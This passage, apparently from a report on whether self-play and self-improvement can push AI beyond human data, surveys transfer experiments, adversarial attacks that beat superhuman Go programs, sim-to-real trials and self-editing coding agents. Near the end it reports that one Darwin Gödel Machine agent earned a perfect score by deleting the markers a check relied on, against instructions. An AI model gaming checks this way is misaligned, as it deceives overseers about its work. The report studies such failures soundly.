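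The training method has transferred well between games. AlphaZero used one algorithm to master chess, shogi and Go, with a separate copy trained for each. The trained systems have a more mixed record when given new tasks or unfamiliar situations.

### Game programs on changed boards

Marcus complained that AlphaZero could not cope with variations of a game without more training, and Canaan and colleagues repeat the point, but neither tested it. An experiment from the same period supports him. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a DeepMind algorithm by trial and error on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When they then moved the paddle slightly higher or put a wall in the way, the program played far worse, although a person would need only a few seconds to adjust. It seems to have learned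 which movements suit which pictures, without learning that balls bounce off paddles. Vicarious was promoting a rival method, so it had a reason to choose changes that would show this weakness.

Much of the weakness comes from training on a single version of the game. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a Go program that trains one network on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under several versions of the rules. Self-play can therefore produce a program that copes with such changes, provided its developers think to include them in training.

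### Language models trained on mathematics

Language models should transfer better than game programs, because they start with some knowledge of almost every subject. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics from practising only on code support this expectation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far such gains transfer in over 20 open models that other groups had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more than models trained to imitate worked solutions, whatever their size or family.

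The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other two learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, which reasoned at length for one copy and answered more directly for the other. The table gives average scores in per cent over four tests of each kind, calculated from the individual test scores.

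| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitating long reasoning | Imitating direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved performance on all three groups of tasks, while imitation badly damaged the model's performance on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and so changes it less. They found that reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, reinforcement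 learning mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the problem.

The size of the transfer depends heavily on two tests. Huan and colleagues measure it with a transferability index:

index = average relative gain on the other tests / average relative gain in mathematics × 100

A rise from 10 to 15, for example, is a relative gain of 50%. The model trained by reinforcement learning gained an average of 176% in mathematics and 52% on tasks needing little reasoning, so its index for those tasks is about 29. Most of the 52% gain came from one test, answering questions in a conversation, where its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%. The other three gains were 14%, 9% and 1%. Without the conversation test, the index would be about 5.

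Planning stands out in a similar way among the other reasoning tests. Its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to between 68 and 70 with either kind of imitation. A likely explanation for such similar gains from different methods is that the original model could do much of the task but did not answer in the form the test required. Averaged over the remaining tests of science, programming and medical knowledge, reinforcement learning raised the score from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitating long reasoning raised it only to 37.5. The transfer from reinforcement learning is real but uneven, with a gain of 15.1 points in science and only 2.6 on the medical questions.

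The original training text may explain some of the unevenness. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six kinds of problem. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other kinds, but logic puzzles, simulation tasks and questions about tables improved only when models trained on them directly. The paper attributes this to the human text models start from, which contains far more of the first three. If that is right, gains spread most easily to fields that people have already written a great deal about, including some dangerous ones. There is less reason to expect sudden competence at a task with no written record.

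### From simple games to mathematics

SPIRAL (2025) tested whether skill at games transfers to other tasks by having a language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, play simple games against itself. The researchers reported that practising only Kuhn poker, a three-card game, improved the model's results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although this training included no mathematics problems. The model also did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games by expert players. The researchers suggest that poker taught habits that also help in mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

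A later experiment with a better control makes this striking result look more ordinary. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained game programs by self-play on four small board games, including Connect 4 and a simplified Othello. For thousands of positions, they turned the program's search into text that compared the best move with an alternative and followed the likely replies. They then trained language models on these explanations.

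After Molfetta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on moves chosen by the self-taught experts, its average over six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in 15 games it had not practised rose from 15% to 45%. They trained another copy on moves chosen by a simple program that followed fixed rules and did no search. That copy reached 33.9 in mathematics and won 35% of its games, so nearly four-fifths of the gain in mathematics did not depend on the self-taught experts.

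Other models gained much less. Molfetta and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen3-8B, letting it reason at length before answering, and training on games raised its mathematics score only from 74.9 to 75.0. A Llama model's score fell from 19.5 to 19.2. Training on games may bring out abilities that some models already have, as random rewards may have done when they improved a Qwen mathematics model. More varied practice helped a little. When the researchers replaced the four games with five others and nine variations of each, the 4B model scored 39.2 in mathematics and also did better in unfamiliar games.

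### Predicting human data without training on it

All these language models started from human text, so we can't tell from them what self-generated practice teaches by itself. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting two small networks with random settings. One, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language, and each program produces a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) when run. The other, the learner, practises predicting each byte from those before it, and never trains on text, pictures or sound.

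It is hard to decide which programs to reward. If the generator got more reward for sequences that were hard to predict, it could fill them with random numbers, from which nobody can learn anything. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the change that a new sequence would make to the learner with the learner's overall change during the second half of its training so far. The more closely the two changes are related, the larger the reward. A sequence the learner has already mastered would change it very little, and random noise would change it in ways unrelated to that overall change, so both get almost no reward.

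With this reward, the generator found programs that produce Fibonacci numbers and other well-known sequences within 512 rounds. The researchers also drew 164 million programs at random, and none produced the Fibonacci numbers.

They then measured how well the learner predicted human writing, pictures, music and DNA. The measure is bits per byte, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the byte that actually came next. Spreading the probability evenly over all 256 values costs 8 bits, and lower scores are better. These are the results for learners with a million parameters:

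| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Pictures | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

This is a cleaner test of transfer than any experiment that starts with an existing language model. The learner could not have remembered human text, because its training included none. It also gained nothing on random bytes, which have no pattern to find. The test isn't perfectly clean, because Cowsik and colleagues chose some training settings by checking the results on web text and DNA, and people designed the programming language and the reward.

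The effect is easy to detect but small in practical terms. A score of 5.34 bits per byte means that the learner typically gave the right byte of web text a probability of about 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 256 for an even guess. A predictor using only how often each character occurs in English prose would do better, at about 4.5 bits, and a large language model trained on text scores about one bit or less.

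More computing power does improve the learner. Cowsik and colleagues fitted its results to the equation L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the score in bits per byte, C is the amount of computing, and E is a floor that more self-play would not lower. For web text, α is 0.123, so ten times as much computing reduces the part of L above the floor by about a quarter. Part of the floor comes from facts about the world, such as which city is the capital of Peru, that no amount of practice on invented programs could reveal.

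The learner picked up something more general. It could often work out a rule from examples and apply it with no further training. For instance, it began to add pairs of numbers correctly after about eight examples. Self-play also gave a model of 24 million parameters a head start when the researchers later trained it on natural data. Not counting the self-play, it needed 35% less sound data and 28% less picture data to reach its final level, but most of its lead had disappeared by the end.

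For the ceiling premise, this is better evidence than "zero data" systems built on Qwen, because the useful structure cannot have come from human writing. It is weaker evidence about reach, because predicting the next byte is far from carrying out a task and all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues present the experiment as a way to isolate the part of learning that computing alone can supply, not as a proposal to replace natural data.

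### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A system may also fail at a task it has mastered. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such failures in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for the moves it would play in any position, but could not change the network or break the rules of Go.

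The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

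Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of games when using 4,096 simulations a move, which makes it much stronger than any person. It still lost 72% with 10 million simulations a move, which can take over an hour.

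The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won once after giving it a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

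KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used 32 simulations a move, but it started winning again after more training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other repairs. One was an arms race of nine rounds, with KataGo training against the latest adversary in each round and the adversary then training against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, to test whether the fault lay in the kind of network KataGo used. They trained new adversaries against the later versions and both repairs.

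| Program | Simulations per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
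| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat, since a 42% win rate for the attacker at 65,536 simulations is a clear improvement on 72% at 10 million. Some attacks also succeed less often when the program looks further ahead. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round arms race in 81% of games at 512 simulations but in only 4% at 4,096. Even so, no repair withstood a new adversary trained to defeat it, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a person who has seen it once can easily recognise.

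Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly. If so, training against varied opponents might help. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying this and finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, but they did not test either idea.

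### What a high average leaves out

OpenAI's Dota 2 program had a similar weakness. After it beat the world champions, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of its competitive games. Yet Canaan and colleagues report that one human team beat it ten times in a row. If the program had an independent 0.6% chance of losing each game, the chance of it losing any particular ten games would be less than one in 10²². The team had almost certainly found a winning approach and repeated it.

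A low average failure rate is not enough for high-stakes deployment. A program that controls payments or weapons may handle nearly every ordinary case better than a person and still fail whenever somebody sets up a situation that triggers a fault. Long use may not reveal the fault. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of their attacks, which they found by training a program to look for weaknesses.

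The comparison is limited because few hospitals face an opponent who is trying to make their software fail. Positions like those in the ring attack are also so rare in normal play that KataGo remains an excellent adviser for an honest player. But banks, armies and computer networks do have opponents, who can copy an attack once someone publishes it. Other superhuman programs shared the weakness, and the original adversary beat the Go program Leela Zero in 6.1% of games without having trained against it. Unusual situations can also arise by accident.

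The Go results also complicate the oversight premise. An amateur watching the ring form can see a danger that a superhuman program misses, so people can sometimes correct a system that outperforms them. But they need to know what to look for, and in Go they learned that from a search that took as much as 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar environments

None of this justifies assuming that AI will keep failing outside its training. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. It has to discover both by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the leading AI models scored near zero. The April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a best score of 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude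 Opus 4.6.

By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). So within six months, the March results no longer supported the argument that AI systems can't learn their way around an unfamiliar environment.

The foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each environment, passes on its actions and manages the record of what has happened so far. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so it is the score to compare with the earlier ones. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the information it has in view as it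 works. OpenAI says that its model "saturates" the test. The foundation says it isn't claiming the model has artificial general intelligence, the ability to do the full range of things people can do.

The higher score also matters for judging danger, because a company or an attacker would use whatever software made the model most capable. A safety test that used only a standard harness could miss more than a third of what the model can do. Neither score measures how the model would perform against someone trying to make it fail, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

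The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from learning without human data, because these models were first trained on human text. The companies may have then trained them on large numbers of other interactive games, which would make ARC-AGI-3 more familiar to them than it looks. That would still be concerning, because practice in some environments would have prepared the models for others that the companies had not built.

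## Trials that move from simulation to the physical world

In all the experiments so far, AI systems practiced inside a computer, where they could practice quickly and their mistakes hurt nobody. Systems that fly drones, drive cars or treat patients can practice much less in the physical world, because they gain experience in real time and their failures can destroy equipment or kill people.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, or about 19 a second. If each game were instead an hour-long physical trial, such as a drive across a city, running them one after another would take about 560 years. A thousand cars driving at once would need about 200 days, and finishing in 72 hours would take about 68,000 cars. AlphaGo Zero also started by playing random moves, and nobody would allow cars to start by driving randomly through a city.

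A simulator shortens the time at much lower cost. The fastest one described below runs 360,000 times faster than real time on one computer with eight graphics chips, so it would simulate the 560 years in about 14 hours. Some learning methods also need less practice. In 2022, researchers in California trained a four-legged robot to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour of real-world practice, though a small robot can fall many times without much harm.

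Differences between a simulator and the physical world, known as the reality gap, make a system trained in the simulator perform worse outside it. Systems tend to learn to exploit the simulator's errors, because doing so earns more reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. The cars learned to take sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, and kept doing so until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. Hwang (2018) pointed out in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power can replace real data only if the simulation is realistic enough for the task.

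### Drone racing

The clearest success is in drone racing, where people steer small four-rotor aircraft through gates while watching video from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies itself using only its own sensors and computer. One part of its software estimates the drone's position from the camera and motion sensors. The other part, a small neural network, controls the flight. The network learned entirely by trial and error in a simulator, without copying human flying. It earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and lost reward for crashing.

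The main training took 50 minutes on one desktop computer and covered 100 million decisions. At 100 decisions a second, that is about 12 days of flying. Training in the simulator alone gives poor results on a real drone, so Kaufmann and colleagues also flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds while cameras in the hall recorded its exact position. They measured the errors in the drone's estimates of its position and how its movements differed from the simulator's predictions. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million decisions.

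Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of the 25 races, including most of its races against each champion. An evenly matched opponent would win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time, so the result shows that Swift raced as well as the champions but is weak evidence that it raced better. Swift flew the fastest race, in 17.47 seconds, half a second faster than the best human time. It had some unfair advantages, including a reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, though its camera took only a quarter as many pictures a second as the pilots' cameras.

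Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision, four with the opponent and four with a gate. Swift didn't account for its opponent, so it flew just as riskily when it was well ahead, whereas a human pilot in the lead can slow down. Human pilots can also keep racing after a crash if the drone still works, which Swift had not learned to do, and they cope with lighting changes that could make Swift fail.

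The 50 minutes also leaves out a lot of preparation. Kaufmann and colleagues had used flights on the same track to model the air's effect on the drone, and other researchers had worked on the problem for years. At a competition in 2019, the two best self-flying drones took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

Later races were stricter. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers supplied the drones and chose a hall without a motion-tracking system. *MonoRace* (2026) describes these conditions and the winning entry from Delft University of Technology, which used one camera. It flew two laps in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former human world champions, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Its control network also learned in a simple, fast simulator, but people still designed much of the rest of the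 system. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that no drone had yet reached this level after learning the whole task, from camera image to control command, and using only its onboard computer.

In January 2026, an AI drone from the team TII Racing flew the fastest lap of the A2RL Drone Championship, but the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly won the final, according to the organisers' press release in ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that each side had won four races when the AI drone hit a gate in the ninth and could not recover. A researcher on its team said that the drone, unlike Kim, could not recover from a crash, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could also upset it. In a separate race between four AI drones, two hit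 gates almost at once and a third spun off course.

AI drones had become much faster since Swift, but they still failed in some of the same ways. A race is a low-risk place to discover these failures, because a crash loses only a drone and a lap time. For a delivery drone over a crowded street, recovering from a knock would matter more than arriving half a second sooner.

### Self-play driving

A car has to respond to others around it much more than a racing drone does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple in which up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world. One neural network controls them all. To stop them from behaving identically, the simulator gives each a different mixture of rewards, so some drive cautiously, some are likely to run red lights,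 and a few will drive against the traffic. None can see the others' rewards.

The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, it would have cost under $8,000. The network then beat the best specialised program on each of three standard driving tests, without having trained on any of them. Two of the tests used recordings of real traffic, with simple programs controlling the other cars. On one of these two, the network had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault.

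The network in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents in the paper's own simulator, with every road user set to drive safely. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres between crashes reported to the police. This comparison favours the network, because its traffic consisted of copies of itself, while human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, lost or looking at their phones. The network also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, without having to find them in a camera image. The paper acknowledges that its results are not yet evidence about driving on real roads. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended the approach to simulated camera images.

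The attempt in Tartu suggests that such results are hard to repeat. On a standard set of simulated routes, Sisask and colleagues scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's network had scored 93. Their two networks were a tenth of the size and had far less practice, 630 years for one and 57 for the other, so scale may explain part of the gap. But one fault came from the reward. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through on red. More practice would not remove this incentive. The researchers concluded that their collision rates were still too high for real roads and that the traffic-light rule needed rewriting.

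### Why driving needs some knowledge of people

In Go, an opponent gains no advantage by playing strangely against someone who has found the best strategy. But driving depends on conventions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but only if everyone does the same. Cars that practise among themselves can settle on either side, and a simulator filled with their copies will show no problem, even if people on real roads drive on the other side.

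Sisask and colleagues arranged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, where a line marked that the side-road car should give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, their behaviour changed in only one case. The cars had learned to avoid each other without using the rule human drivers rely on. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested self-taught drivers at stages throughout a long training run. These drivers almost never hit copies of themselves, but did worse among cars controlled by a different program.

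One remedy is to write more of the rules of the road into the reward. Gigaflow did this, with nine separately tuned terms. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried using a little human driving instead. They first trained a small network to imitate recordings of human drivers. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A penalty discouraged the second network from making choices that the first would find unlikely:

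penalty = λ · Σ τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability that the imitating network gives to an action a, π(a) is the probability that the self-play network gives to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitating network would brake with a probability of 80% and accelerate with a probability of 20%. If the self-play network would brake 20% of the time and accelerate 80% of the time, the sum is 0.83. If it would brake 70% of the time and accelerate 30% of the time, the sum is 0.03. The self-play network can therefore depart from human habits when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

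Cornelisse and colleagues tested the results in 10,000 recorded nine-second scenes, in which the other road users moved as they had in the recordings.

| Human driving used in training | Collisions that were the network's fault | Left the road | Arrived without either kind of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
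| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

(The last column counts every collision, including those that were someone else's fault.)

Adding half an hour of human driving data to the network's training cut the collisions that were its fault by two-thirds. By comparison, a program trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The network's remaining collisions were also milder. About one of 62 changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with about 50 of 213 without human data. The network trained only by self-play had tended to rush and squeeze through narrow gaps because nothing in its training encouraged it to arrive at a normal pace.

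Despite this improvement, the network left the road more than twice as often after learning from half an hour of human driving, and its overall success rate hardly changed. An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes amounts to one every 21 minutes of driving. That rate overstates the danger on a real road, because recorded cars cannot brake to avoid an accident, but it is still far worse than a safe driver's. The simulator's maps, starting positions and destinations came from real recordings, even for the network listed as using no human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether any of these results would carry over to real traffic.

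These experiments qualify the premise that human data puts a ceiling on performance. The data did not limit how well the networks could drive, and most of their skill came from self-play. But in traffic, "better than people" is only a clear standard if it includes how well a driver gets on with people. *SPACeR* (2025) calls self-taught drivers' differences from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads.

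### Air combat

Air combat has gone further than driving in one respect, because pilots have tested trained systems in full-sized aircraft. In August 2020, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest. A program from the small company Heron Systems, trained by reinforcement learning, beat the other teams' programs and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But the simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position at all times, which no real aircraft has. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots to make because they risk a collision that would hurt no one in a simulation but could kill pilots in real aircraft.

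DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate how other aircraft handle. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, for more than 17 hours in all. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour and as close as 2,000 feet. DARPA has not said who won, but it said that the safety pilots on board, who could switch the AI off, never had to during the dogfights.

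DARPA counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and more than 100,000 lines of changes to software the aircraft needed to fly safely. That is about 5,000 lines per flight, all of which had to be checked before anyone's life depended on them. The flights averaged about one every two weeks, and AlphaGo Zero could have played 23 million games in two weeks.

The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing reported a newer trial in June 2025. Helsing's AI program flew a Gripen E fighter, with a safety pilot on board, in simulated combat at distances too great for pilots to see each other. The program also told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was another real fighter. Combat at this distance depends less on the exact flow of air over the wings and more on radar and missiles, so simulating it requires different information, much of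 which armed forces keep secret.

An AI system has crossed the reality gap in air combat, where errors are grave. It took three years to get from the 5–0 win in simulation to the first dogfight against a person in a real aircraft, and people were ready to take over throughout. The AI itself did not require these precautions, and in a war, with no pilot on board to protect, a government might decide to go without them.

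### Learning to treat sepsis

Doctors can't let a program learn by trying random drugs on patients, and no simulator reliably predicts how a very ill person will respond to treatment, so the program has to learn from records of past treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried this in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat it partly with fluids and with drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

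The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, using measurements taken every four hours, and sorted treatments into 25 combinations of doses of fluid and blood-vessel drugs. The program received 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. From about 17,000 hospital stays, it calculated which treatment had the best expected result for each group. On average, it recommended less fluid and more of the drugs than doctors had given. In a separate set of about 79,000 stays, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended.

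This evidence can mislead because doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever anyone does. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that a policy of choosing doses at random, or of never treating anyone, could produce a similar pattern, in which patients seemed to do best when their doctors agreed with the policy. The pattern is therefore no basis for using a policy to treat patients.

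Komorowski and colleagues also used a statistical method that gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the program's choices. This is sounder in principle, but the estimate can end up depending on very few patients. Suppose a patient's treatment involves 18 decisions, one every four hours for three days, and doctors agree with the program 70% of the time. The doctors and the program will agree on all 18 for only 0.16% of patients. Records may also omit what the doctor saw at the bedside, such as a patient's colour or breathing, and the program can then wrongly attribute the effect of the patient's unrecorded condition to a drug.

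Larger and more careful studies have followed. In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues published a study in JAMA on when to start giving the drug vasopressin to patients with septic shock. Their program would have given it to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. Patients treated as the program recommended had about 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjusting for other recorded differences. Only a randomized trial could rule out unrecorded differences as the explanation, and such a trial takes place in real time.

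A few parts of medicine have usable simulators. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. Researchers understand fairly well how insulin affects blood sugar, and a sensor can measure the result within minutes. Sepsis is less well understood, and no sensor can measure the effect of treatment that quickly.

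### How much protection the reality gap gives

The reality gap delays the first success in a field more than it slows later ones. Self-flying drones needed years of work before they could race a champion. Once Kaufmann and colleagues had a good simulator, they could train a new controller in about an hour and correct it with less than a minute of flying. A company with a simulator that good could improve a system overnight and then send the new version to every machine it had sold. The speed premise is therefore weak in a field until someone has a reliable simulator, and much stronger after that.

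Simulators are improving fastest where engineers understand the physics and can measure errors easily, as in flying. They are furthest behind where results depend on human behavior or poorly understood biology. This makes it somewhat less likely that a system will suddenly become superhuman at medicine, but it doesn't prevent a hospital from buying a bad system because its simulated results looked good. Tasks such as breaking into a computer network have no physical gap to cross, because the practice environment can run the same software as the target.

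For physical systems, the length of a training run is a poor guide to how much warning people will get. A regulator would learn more by asking for the simulator's predictions before each real trial, especially its predictions of failure, and comparing them with the results.

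## Measurements and forecasts of AI speeding up AI research

The drones and cars above each got better at one task. AI could also quickly surpass people through recursive self-improvement, which requires AI to get better at making AI. Researchers can now measure parts of that process.

Suppose a language model keeps losing track of long documents. A researcher guesses that its training data included too few of them. Someone then writes code to add more, runs a small training experiment, and judges whether any improvement is real or a fluke. If it looks real, the change goes into the next model, and the process repeats.

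AI now writes most of the code at some companies, and it runs experiments well when a person has set the goal. It is much weaker at choosing which ideas to test and judging the results. Research needs all of these stages, so measuring only one can easily overstate how much AI is speeding up research overall.

### An agent that edits its own program

The smallest version of the loop is a program that improves its own ability to write code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The agent had one tool to run commands and another to view and edit files. Its own program was a folder of code, so it could edit that too.

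The experiment ran for 80 rounds. In each round, a fixed procedure picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its own test attempts, proposed one new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Weak versions stayed in the archive because a change that lowers the score may lead to something better later.

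The agents' scores on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The gains soon tapered off when the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. Better agents therefore seem to have made better changes, a small-scale example of recursive self-improvement.

However, every version of the agent on SWE-bench used the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, so all the improvement came from the software around it. For instance, the agents learned to replace single passages instead of rewriting whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. People wrote the procedure that chose which agents to keep, and the agents could not alter it. After two weeks, the best agent was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but still behind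 companies' private ones.

The scores also somewhat overstate the agents' improvement. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the agents improved from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to compare them, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. Picking the best of many versions on a small test partly selects for luck, which here inflated the gain by almost half.

Some of the gains transferred. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. But an agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

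In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers caught this in a small system that kept a record of every change. This kind of fault would matter most in a loop that ran for many generations.

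### Agents that train other models

A loop that changed the model itself would be a more serious step. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents at Amazon the job of post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a text model to follow instructions and solve problems. The agents competed in a public Nvidia contest in which every entrant started with the same 30-billion-parameter model and tried to make it better at puzzles with a hidden rule.

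Each round used eight agents. One repeated the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the training data or settings. A coordinating agent then read the results and rewrote the plan for the next round. After people had built the starting code, nobody intervened for four rounds, which took several weeks.

| Stage | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
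|---|---|---|
| Recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Round 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Round 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

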